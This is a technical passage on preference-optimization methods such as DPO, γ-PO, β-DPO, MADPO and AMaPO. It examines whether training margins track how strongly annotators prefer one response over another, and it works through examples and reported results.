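Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's vote on a pair and kept the case only if all the other annotators preferred the same response. They averaged the other annotators' grades, then checked whether the held-out annotator shared their preference.

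| Average grade of the other annotators | Held-out votes | Held-out annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The weakest and strongest groups differ by 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.0 to 4.3. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger labels predict more reproducible choices, provided the other annotators agree. They warn that the 100% figures do not imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3.

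The condition is more restrictive than it sounds. When two annotators prefer A and one prefers B, the test counts only the vote for B, because setting aside either vote for A leaves two annotators who disagree.

Nvidia's filter also makes the 100% figures inevitable. It keeps three votes per pair and removes the pair if they span more than two points. A vote of −1 can therefore survive beside two votes of 1, but not beside a vote of 2 or 3, so only the weakest group could contain dissent. The published counts fit this exactly. If 2,349 pairs were unanimous and 118 had one dissenter, the audit would have 7,047 agreeing votes and 118 dissenting ones, which matches the reported total of 7,165 and agreement of 96.35%. A fair test would need the votes from before the filtering.

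Even without this problem, the audit could not show, as Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge, that the grades are equally spaced. It counts whether the held-out annotator chose the same response, and that choice would be the same whether "much better" stood for three units of reward or thirty. It also could not show that the grades are calibrated as confidence, because nobody asked the annotators for probabilities to compare with the agreement rates. Converting the three rates to log-odds anyway would give targets of 3.27, infinity and infinity.

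### From three grades to three numbers

A developer who wants finite margins must choose numbers for the grades. Khorasani and colleagues use 1, 2 and 3 by default. Someone else might think that the step from "better" to "much better" is twice as large as the step below it, and choose 1, 2 and 4. With a loss whose target margin equals the number, the choice has these effects:

| Label | Target with 1, 2, 3 | Predicted preference | Target with 1, 2, 4 | Predicted preference |
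|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| Better | 2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| Much better | 3 | 95% | 4 | 98% |

The predicted preferences for "much better" differ by only three points, but at a beta of 0.1 the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must rise by a further factor of 22,000.

The numbers assigned to the grades can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model gives a "much better" response on two prompts, and a rival gives a "slightly better" one on seven. The rival wins 7 to 6 if the three grades count as 1, 2 and 3, but loses 8 to 7 if they count as 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying all the targets by a constant would not resolve this disagreement, because it leaves the ratios between the grades unchanged.

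The labels don't show which numbering is right, because annotators would have ticked the same boxes under both. Each grade covers a range of felt differences, and the top grade has no upper limit, so "much better" can apply whether the worse response is a clumsy summary or recommends a dangerous dose. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, slight preferences most often went with a one-point difference in helpfulness, and 93.4% of strong preferences went with a difference of three or four points. These differences fit both numberings, and using them to choose between the two would also require the rating points to be equally spaced. Better evidence would have to come from asking annotators different questions, such as how much money an improvement is worth or which of two preferences is stronger.

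### Inferring strength from response times

Annotators also reveal something by how long they take. Psychologists often model a quick choice as a drift-diffusion process, in which evidence for the two options accumulates with random noise until it reaches a boundary. Let $r$ be the reward difference between A and B, and $a$ the distance to either boundary. Sawarni and colleagues use these formulas for the choice and the average decision time:

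$$P(\text{choose A}) = \sigma(2ar), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}.$$

When $r$ is zero, the average time is $a^2$. With $a$ set to 1, the formulas give:

| Reward difference | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Decision times are most useful when choices stop being informative. Doubling the difference from 2 to 4 barely changes what people choose, but it halves the time they take to choose. In principle, decision times could distinguish a pair where the worse response has a spelling error from one where it gives dangerous medical advice, even if everyone picks the better response in both, provided that people decide faster when more is at stake.

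However, the boundary differs between people. An annotator who is twice as cautious, with $a$ at 2, needs an average time of 1.00 for a reward difference of 2, which is as long as the less cautious annotator takes when indifferent. Recorded times also include reading time. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat this extra time as constant for images, but that for text it may depend on the text's characteristics. Their own experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data, including an image task.

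Response times might also help with groups whose members want different things. In an earlier example, a third of people strongly preferred A and the rest mildly preferred B, so the votes came out even. Most of the votes for A would be much faster than the other votes, revealing the difference in intensity. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and times together can recover a population's average preference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. Their main proof requires everyone to have the same boundary, so that a slow answer never comes from caution alone. They tested the method on choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, their estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of separately estimated individual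 preferences, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for an estimate from choices alone.

For language-model responses, the evidence is less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues compared response times, stated grades and agreement among annotators as measures of preference strength in MultiPref. Their method ranks comparisons by strength and trains a reward model to produce reward differences in the same order, so the grades don't need numerical values. To allow for differences between annotators, it ranks response times and stated grades only within each annotator's work.

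On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, using agreement between annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over a standard Bradley–Terry model. Stated grades raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response times did not help. MultiPref's annotators also had to grade each preference and give reasons for it, which may have obscured any link between response time and strength of preference. Agreement did better than stated grades partly because it draws on four people's votes for each pair, while a grade comes from one person.

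### Estimating reliability without asking

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO) takes its information from the model in training instead of from annotators. It gives each label a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the model's predicted probability that people prefer the labelled response, the probability of seeing that label becomes

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p).$$

In RW-DPO, a weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 makes the label irrelevant, and a weight of 0 reverses it. If the model puts 90% on A and the annotator chose B, the label has a probability of 10% at a weight of 1 and 90% at a weight of 0. Without a penalty, training would therefore reverse every label that the model contradicts, so RW-DPO adds one that keeps the weight at 1 unless the contradiction is strong.

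A single vote provides limited evidence of its own reliability. If a label is equally likely to be right or reversed, and the true margin is $d$, even an ideal test misjudges which it is with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, or 10% at a margin of 2.2 and 27% at a margin of 1. Finding every reversed label among $n$ comparisons requires margins of about $\log n$. For 20,000 comparisons, that is 9.9, a margin at which 99.995% of people would agree.

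The paper's language-model experiment randomly flipped 10–30% of the labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. It then used a reward model to compare the trained models with a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO kept its quality as the labels got worse. But it also beat DPO when no flips were added, so repairing flipped labels can't be the only source of its advantage. It lowered the weights of only about 30% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels whose weights it lowered had not been flipped.

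RW-DPO lowers a label's weight when the label contradicts what the model has learned from the other pairs, however strongly the annotator felt, so a low weight doesn't necessarily mean a weak preference. When labels have been flipped at random, such a label is quite likely to be an error. In real data, it may come from someone who wants the 53-word answer about the necklace when most people want the long one.

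## Do the margins of trained models follow preference strength?

A model's margins can end up very different from the ones that would minimize its loss, because training stops early and all pairs share the same parameters. To find out whether the margins follow preference strength, researchers have to compare them with a measure of strength, preferably on pairs the model did not train on.

### Ways to measure tracking

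One way to check whether margins follow preference strength is to compute a correlation. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so it is 1 whenever stronger preferences always have larger margins. Pearson's correlation is 1 only if the margins rise linearly with the strength scores. If three pairs have strengths of 1, 2 and 3 and margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 5, Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's is 0.87. Pearson's correlation is meaningful only if the scores are equally spaced, which is doubtful for graded labels. Neither correlation detects a wrong scale, so margins of 10, 20 and 30 would correlate perfectly with these strengths even though they imply a near-certain preference for all three pairs.

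The order of the responses matters too. Suppose half the pairs have a strength of 1 and half a strength of 3, and a model gives every chosen response a margin of 1. These margins contain no information about strength. But if a researcher lists the two responses in random order, so that half the strengths and margins become negative, Pearson's correlation between them is 0.89. To avoid this, the researcher has to put the chosen response first in every pair.

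Whitfill and Slocum compared margins with stated payments using squared error. This measure detects margins on the wrong scale, but it favours methods trained to minimise the same error.

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes a calibration test for reward models that groups pairs with similar predicted preferences and compares the predictions with the agreement rate in each group. One vote per pair is enough, because the test pools votes within a group. But pooling can hide a model's failure to track preference strength. If half the pairs have an agreement rate of 55% and half have 95%, a model that predicts 75% for every pair is perfectly calibrated.

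Majority labels would distort this test. If each of five annotators has a 70% chance of preferring A, A wins the majority 84% of the time, so a model that matched majority labels would overstate agreement. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports the same kind of error in methods that adjust a model's confidence to fit majority labels. When the methods used one randomly picked annotation per example instead, the calibration error was within 0.6 percentage points of the error with all the annotations.

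Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models were as decisive on divisive pairs as on others, but less decisive on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On these ties, the average predicted preference was 66% after training on majority labels and 58% after training on every vote, which is 13 and 9 points lower than on pairs with clear agreement. In a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, the average reward gap was 7.33 on clear preferences and 3.48 on ties. Reward gaps can therefore shrink when most people are indifferent without shrinking when people disagree.

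A negative margin can correctly track preference strength when the label expresses a minority view. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that DPO raised the margins of majority labels, while the margins of minority labels stayed negative and kept falling. If 30% of people hold the minority view, a margin of −0.85 matches that share, so a falling margin overshoots only once it drops below −0.85.

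### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues designed DPO-PoP (PoP stands for "preference over preferences"), a method that learns about preference strength without numerical ratings. An annotator sees two preference pairs and says which preference is stronger. In the example from the annotation instructions, one prompt asks for a short poem about dogs, and the rejected poem is about a cat. The other prompt asks whether dogs or cats have two hands. The chosen response explains that neither has hands, and the rejected one calls the question invalid. The first preference counts as stronger. The idea comes from MACBETH, a 1994 decision-analysis method that builds numerical scales from qualitative judgments about differences.

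The weaker pair's margin then becomes the stronger pair's offset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(m_s - \text{sg}\big[\text{clip}_{[0,10]}(\hat m_w)\big]\Big).$$

Here $m_s$ is the stronger pair's margin and $\hat m_w$ is the weaker pair's. If the stronger pair has a margin of 1 and the weaker pair has 2.5, the push on the stronger pair is 0.82, compared with 0.27 under DPO. If the weaker pair's margin is 0.2 instead, the push is 0.31.

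The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat the offset as a constant. Without it, the model could lower the loss by shrinking the weaker pair's margin, or even by learning to prefer that pair's rejected response. Clipping keeps the offset between 0 and 10; without it, unbounded margins made the gradients unstable, and the loss could explode. For further stability, Chittepu and colleagues compute the offset with a slowly updated average of the model's recent parameters.

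They tried two ways of choosing which pairs to compare. One is random sampling, which draws two pairs and compares the strength of their preferences. Since only the stronger pair gets a push, strong preferences receive more training. With twice as many comparisons as pairs, each pair appears in four comparisons on average. A pair stronger than 90% of the others gets about 3.6 pushes, and one stronger than only 10% gets about 0.4.

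Iterative sampling instead matches each pair with two weaker ones, so weak preferences get as many pushes as strong ones. This takes more annotation work because someone must first find the weaker pairs.

Neither scheme determines the size of the margins. If the pairs have no responses in common, the comparisons show only the order of the strengths, and the offsets come from the model's own margins. As with other offsets, the margins have no finite target.

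### How closely the margins followed the scores

In the main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback and treated a larger difference between two responses' scores as a stronger preference. Language models, not people, assigned these scores, so the correlations measure only how well the margins follow AI ratings.

The table gives averages over six runs. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Wins are against plain DPO, based on scores from UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

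| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Accuracy | Wins against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.294 | 0.300 | 71.2% | |
| Offset of 1 for every pair | 0.293 | 0.298 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Score difference as offset | 0.343 | 0.345 | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Score difference as weight | 0.338 | 0.345 | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 0.245 | 0.366 | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 0.364 | 0.369 | 71.1% | 62.4% |

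Plain DPO's margins had a Pearson correlation of 0.29 with the score differences, although its training labels contained only the order of each pair. The model must have learned something about strength by pooling similar pairs. A uniform offset made no difference, so the higher correlations came from information about strength rather than from the offset itself.

The improvement is modest. Squaring the correlations shows that plain DPO's margins account for about 9% of the variance in score differences, and those of random DPO-PoP for about 13%. This is an easy test, because the same scoring system supplied the strength information for training. Noise in the scores probably lowers all the correlations, but the experiment has no human judgments to check against. The pattern was similar for Llama 3.1 8B, with Pearson correlations of 0.32 for plain DPO, 0.38 for score-based offsets and 0.40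 for random DPO-PoP.

Iterative DPO-PoP had the highest accuracy and the lowest Pearson correlation. Its high Spearman correlation shows that it ordered the preferences by strength about as well as the random version, but its margins did not rise in proportion to the scores. It ranked more of the weak pairs correctly but fewer of the strong ones.

Chittepu and colleagues tested how much the strength labels contributed by reversing half of them at random, which left the labels with no information. Correlations and win rates fell for both versions of DPO-PoP, but the iterative version's accuracy rose slightly. They attribute its accuracy mainly to the sampling scheme, which includes many comparisons among weak preferences. A rough count supports this explanation. If iterative sampling draws the weaker pairs uniformly, a very weak pair appears in many comparisons, and reversing half the labels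 means that training often treats it as the stronger one. Training then pushes up the margin of a pair at the 10th percentile of strength about three times as often as that of a pair at the 90th.

### Better tracking without better responses

Chittepu and colleagues also ran an experiment with only 5,000 pairs, in which GPT-4.1 judged which preferences were stronger. After they removed ties, its judgments matched the order of the UltraFeedback scores 75.4% of the time.

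| Method | Pearson | Accuracy | Wins against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.117 | 62.8% | |
| Offset of 1 for every pair | 0.104 | 61.5% | 53.1% |
| Score difference as offset | 0.105 | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Score difference as weight | 0.151 | 64.0% | 50.7% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 0.141 | 63.0% | 62.2% |

Score-based offsets lowered the correlation between margins and scores, yet the resulting model beat plain DPO 56.9% of the time. Score-based weights gave the highest correlation and the highest accuracy, but that model did no better than plain DPO. A developer who chose the method with the highest correlation would therefore have picked weights and got the weaker model. Offsets also did better than weights on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. The length-corrected win rates were 10.4% for offsets, 8.1% for weights and 7.7% for plain DPO.

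In a test with 7,500 pairs, raising the number of comparisons per pair from one to eight increased random DPO-PoP's win rate from 57% to 77%, while its Pearson correlation fell slightly, from 0.239 to 0.232. More comparisons also meant more training steps, so the gain may not come from better information about strength. To check this on the full dataset, where DPO-PoP took twice as many steps as the other methods, the team trained the others for twice as long. The best of them then won 59.5% of the time, still below DPO-PoP's 62.4%.

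Correlation and quality can differ because the correlation is measured on responses in the dataset, while the win rate depends on new responses that the model writes. Some of the benefit of an offset also doesn't come from tracking preference strength, since models trained with a uniform offset of 1 won more than half the time in both experiments.

Another problem is that the instructions for GPT-4.1 define a preference as weak if the two responses are very similar. By that definition, the preference between two sets of medicine instructions that differ only in the dose could count as weak, although the wrong dose might kill someone. The labels may therefore reflect how different the responses look more than how much the difference matters. Chittepu and colleagues did not ask people to make these comparisons, so it is unknown how reliably human annotators could compare preferences about unrelated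 prompts.

### Length as a distortion

A response's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, so small changes per token add up in long responses. Suppose training makes each token of the chosen response about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is 0.5 if both responses have 50 tokens and 4 if both have 400. The predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response is then 62% for the short pair and 98% for the long pair, even if people's preference is equally strong in both.

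Differences in length within a pair also affect the margin. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that the margin tends to be too large when the chosen response is much longer and too small when it is shorter, which encourages verbosity. This holds when the chosen response's tokens gain probability, but likelihood displacement can reverse it. If each of 400 chosen tokens loses 0.05 in log-probability and each of 100 rejected tokens loses 0.1, the margin is −1 even though the chosen response lost less per token, because it has four times as many tokens.

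Length bias may not show up on the dataset's own pairs. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found little or no relation between length and implicit reward on preference data similar to the training data, but on the trained models' own responses, length explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this as a structural vulnerability of DPO-like losses.

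Length bias in implicit rewards can affect training when developers use those rewards to label new data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the responses with higher implicit rewards were on average 1,031 characters longer than the ones they were paired with. Adding a length term to the reward changed the average difference to −21 characters. Some of the original bias probably came from annotators, who often prefer longer answers, so not all of it is an error in measuring their preferences.

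A common remedy is length normalization. *Limite 1B* (2026), for example, replaces the sum of the token log ratios with their average and uses a beta of 5. Both margins in the example with 50 and 400 tokens are then 0.5. Length can also distort noise estimates. Khorasani and colleagues show that two prompts can appear to need different noise scales only because their response lengths vary by different amounts, and that normalization removes this effect in a controlled case.

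But averaging over tokens can understate a difference that depends on one word. Suppose two answers are identical except that one gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Training opens a log-ratio gap of 4 at that token and changes nothing else. Summing over tokens with a beta of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.4 at any length. Averaging with a beta of 5 gives a margin of 0.5 for 40-token answers and 0.05 for 400-token answers.

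### Margins on unfamiliar responses

To measure preference strength on new responses, a model should at least rank them correctly, and even this has proved difficult. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) counts a pair as correctly ranked if the trained model is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. A positive margin does not guarantee this. Several well-known models from 2023 and 2024 ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly in most of the datasets.

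The same team tracked a DPO run of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. When validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model had ranked wrongly. Its margins had grown mostly on pairs that were already in the right order. If the reference model favours the rejected response by $c$ units of log-probability, the margin must exceed $\beta c$ before the order changes. The margin needed to correct a ranking therefore depends on the reference model's error, not on how strongly people prefer the chosen response. Chen and colleagues also found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

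Implicit rewards also tend to generalize worse than explicit reward models, which compute a score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds using the same UltraFeedback pairs, loss and six starting models. The table shows how often each kind gave the chosen response the higher reward.

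| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, but it depends heavily on wording. In a smaller experiment, the team trained models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. When the team paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had reversed the order of most paraphrases.

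Razin and colleagues explain this by looking at a single training step. An explicit reward rises for any response whose internal representation resembles that of the chosen response, whatever words it uses. An implicit reward rises only if the response becomes more probable. Because the probabilities of all possible next words sum to one, making "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer can make "Absolutely" less likely, although both express agreement. Two answers with the same content can therefore have very different margins against the same alternative. The study measured only whether models ranked the better response higher, not whether margins matched the strength of preference, but a model that often gets the ranking wrong after a paraphrase is unlikely to get the strength right.

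A model with an accurate implicit reward may still be unable to write good responses. Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model never produced a correct route.

Implicit rewards also did worse than explicit ones on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B model scored 55.4%, while four explicit reward models scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. The models were trained on different data, so this comparison is less informative than the controlled one.

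The errors of implicit rewards are partly systematic. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared implicit margins on UltraFeedback with the margins of a separate reward model and found only a weak correlation. Some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative margins under the other model. Yet the implicit margins of two Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, correlated strongly with each other. The two models had evidently learned something in common that the reward model did not measure, perhaps including a sensitivity to wording or length. Averaging the margins of several DPO models would reduce their random errors but leave any shared bias.

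## Should clear pairs or close pairs get the larger push?

Because DPO's push fades as a margin grows, clear pairs, where one response is far better, soon get little further training. Several methods adjust the push for each pair and call the result an adaptive margin, but they do so in opposite directions. Some require a larger margin for clear pairs and a smaller one for close pairs, on the grounds that labels on close pairs are noisy. Others give less weight to clear pairs, which a model soon learns and then overfits, and more to pairs that are close or that the model ranks in the wrong order.

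### Asking more of clear pairs

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between close and clear pairs with advice on work stress. In the close pair, one response suggests outdoor sports at weekends and the other suggests stretching during breaks. In the clear pair, one suggests talking to friends and the other suggests drinking more alcohol.

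Their method, γ-PO, subtracts a target $\gamma_i$ from each margin $m_i$, as ODPO does with its offset. But it computes the targets from the model's own margins and uses no ratings. For a group of $n$ recent pairs, the targets must average a fixed value $\gamma_0$, and γ-PO chooses them to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\sigma(m_i-\gamma_i) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big], \qquad p_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{n\gamma_0}.$$

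The first term lowers targets where that reduces the loss most, which is on close and misranked pairs. Since the average is fixed, clear pairs get higher targets. The second term keeps the targets from spreading too far apart. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\gamma_i = K\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma_0}{\tau}\,\sigma(\gamma_i-m_i)\right),$$

where $K$ is the same for every pair in the group.

It follows that the largest target is at most $e^{\gamma_0/\tau}$ times the smallest, and that the target rises more slowly than the margin. A clear pair therefore still gets a smaller push than a close one, and γ-PO only narrows the difference. Gemma 2 9B performed best at a $\tau$ of 20, where the targets stayed between about 4.4 and 5.8, and worse at smaller values of $\tau$, which let the targets vary more.

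Sun and colleagues also relate γ-PO to label smoothing with an assumed share $\varepsilon$ of flipped labels. They look for the $\varepsilon$ that makes a smoothed loss equal to γ-PO's, and conclude that close pairs get more smoothing. Their formula doesn't support this when a pair has a small positive margin and a lowered target. With a margin of 0.5 and a target lowered from 1 to 0.9, it gives an $\varepsilon$ of about −9%, but a flip rate can't be negative. Matching the pushes instead of the losses gives about +1.6%, so their intuition holds for a single training step. The two methods still differ, because only smoothing stops increasing the margin at a finite value.

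In the main experiment, each of four models wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair, so the data already leaned towards clear pairs. The table compares SimPO, which uses one fixed target, with its γ-PO version. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are length-controlled.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, γ-PO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, γ-PO |
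|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.3% | 55.4% | 31.5% | 37.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3% | 31.2% | 20.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.9% | 72.0% | 55.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.3% | 39.0% | 59.0% | 64.8% |

γ-PO scored higher in all eight comparisons, but standard errors on AlpacaEval were about 1.4 points, and only Qwen's gain there was clearly larger than that. Adding uniform label smoothing to SimPO produced much of the Qwen gain. Averaged over three win rates, Qwen scored 40.2% with SimPO, 44.0% with SimPO plus smoothing and 46.0% with the γ-PO version.

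If γ-PO works by discounting noisy labels, its advantage should grow as labels get worse. With Mistral, however, the γ-PO version's lead over SimPO fell from 2.1 points on the original labels to 1.4 points with 10% of labels flipped and 1.6 points with 20% flipped.

AlphaDPO also asks more of pairs that the model already separates. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, replace the reference model with

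$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; U(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $U$ is a uniform distribution. In a DPO-style loss, this reference subtracts $\alpha$ times the pair's ordinary DPO margin. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a pair with a margin of 3 gets an offset of 0.3, and a pair with a margin of 0.2 gets an offset of 0.02. AlphaDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of up to 58.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

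### Asking more of close pairs

The opposite approach began with an experiment on beta by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) in *β-DPO*. They used Anthropic's dialogue data unchanged as "low gap" pairs, and made "high gap" pairs by replacing each rejected response with one written by a small Pythia model. On the low-gap data, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap data, a higher beta tended to help. The rejected responses in the two datasets also came from different sources, so the size of the gap may not fully explain the result.

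Their method therefore raises beta when margins are large. It could set beta separately for each pair, but this made training unstable, so it uses the average margin $\bar M$ of each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1+\alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]\beta_0.$$

Here $M_0$ is a running average of past margins and $\beta_0$ is the usual beta. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the batch average is 1 above the running average, beta rises from 0.1 to 0.15. This cuts the push on the log-ratio gap by about two-thirds for a pair with a margin of 3, and raises it by about 40% for a pair in the same batch with a margin of 0.2.

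β-DPO also favours pairs with margins near the average when it samples from a batch. This drops pairs with very large margins, from which the model has little to learn, and pairs with very negative ones, which may be mislabelled. It thus takes the worry about noise seriously too.

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that β-DPO gives clear and close pairs in a batch the same beta. Beta can even turn negative, which would reverse the training. At an $\alpha$ of 0.5, this happens when the batch average is more than 2 below the running average. Rho's alternative, MADPO, first trains a reward model and then weights each pair's DPO loss. Let $g$ be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The weight is

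$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,g)}{\sigma(g)} \;\text{ if } g > -T, \text{ and } 1 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad c = c_{\min} + \frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(|g|-T)}}.$$

The coefficient $c$ is above 1 for gaps smaller than the threshold $T$ and below 1 for larger ones, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply $c$ changes.

If the labels occur as often as the reward model predicts, the best margin for a close pair with reward gap $g$ is $c\,g$. With $c$ at 2, a reward gap of 1 gets a margin of 2. MADPO can reduce the margin of a clear pair only slightly. When $g$ is above the threshold, the best margin is $\log\sigma(cg) - \log\sigma(-g)$, which is never more than 0.69 below $g$.

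Rho tested it on movie reviews with a small 270-million-parameter Gemma model. A sentiment classifier gave each review a true reward between −3 and 3, and Rho used these rewards, with random noise, to simulate choices. The table shows the average true reward of the reviews the trained models wrote.

| Preference pairs | DPO | β-DPO | MADPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviews by the model | 1.62 | 1.67 | 2.23 |
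| Half of each kind | 1.71 | 1.84 | 2.23 |
| A review by the model and a real negative review | 1.48 | 1.76 | 1.95 |

MADPO's lead was largest when both reviews in a pair came from the model, which made most pairs close. A version that only amplified close pairs matched or nearly matched the full method, which is consistent with the weak effect on clear pairs.

However, the experiment doesn't show that clear pairs should get a smaller push. True reward gaps could not exceed 6, yet several of the tested thresholds were 7 or 10. At those thresholds, an accurate reward model would place every pair below the threshold, and MADPO would amplify them all. Higher thresholds worked better on the two datasets with real negative reviews. Multiplying every target by $c$ has the same effect as dividing beta by $c$, and Rho ran DPO only at a beta of 0.1. A lower beta might have closed much of the performance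 gap between DPO and MADPO.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, focus on whether the model ranks a pair correctly. They argue that existing losses waste training on pairs in the right order and do too little for pairs in the wrong one. Like SimPO, AMaPO uses a length-normalized score gap $s$ without a reference model. Within a batch, let $\mu$ be the average gap and $\nu$ the standard deviation. The offset and loss are

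$$\gamma = \max\left(\frac{\mu - s}{\nu}\,\mu,\; 0\right), \qquad \Delta = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \gamma = 0\\ \beta e^{\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma>0\end{cases}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(s-\Delta).$$

Training treats $\Delta$ as a constant. When the average gap is positive, pairs above it get no offset and pairs below it get a large one. A beta of 3 worked best in a test with Llama 3 8B. At that setting, the offset jumps from 0 to 3 as a pair's gap drops just below the average. If the average is 1, the push jumps from 0.27 to 0.88. If the average gap is negative, the formula works backwards and gives the offset to pairs above the average.

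AMaPO's experiments also included AlphaDPO, which allows a direct comparison between the two approaches. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 46.6% | 46.1% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 17.2% | 24.3% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 34.2% | 34.5% |

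AMaPO was clearly better when training started from a base model with only supervised fine-tuning. For the instruct models, which had already been trained more extensively, the two methods performed about equally well. They were also close on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can recognize subtle differences in quality. AMaPO's average was 0.3 points lower for one model and 0.3 to 1.5 points higher for the others.

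Deng and colleagues also tested a version that keeps some offset for correctly ranked pairs. With the base Llama model, the win rate fell from 26.3% to 22.3%. With the instruct model, it rose from 46.1% to 48.6%, although the MT-Bench score dropped from 7.2 to 6.7. Withholding the offset from correctly ranked pairs therefore doesn't always improve results.

### A close pair and a clear pair

In this example, half the pairs in a batch have a gap of 0.2, half have a gap of 3, and all the labels are correct. So that the rules can be compared, each number serves as the DPO margin, the AMaPO score gap and the reward model's gap. γ-PO's average target and $\tau$ are both 1, and AMaPO's beta is 3. MADPO has a threshold of 2, with $c_{\max}$ at 2, $c_{\min}$ at 0.5 and $\lambda$ at 1. The table gives the push on each pair.

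| Loss | Close pair | Clear pair | Close divided by clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.45 | 0.047 | 9.5 |
| Fixed target of 1 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 5.8 |
| γ-PO (targets 0.76 and 1.24) | 0.64 | 0.15 | 4.3 |
| MADPO (weights 1.06 and 0.94) | 0.48 | 0.045 | 10.6 |
| AMaPO (offsets 14.9 and 0) | 1.00 | 0.047 | 21 |

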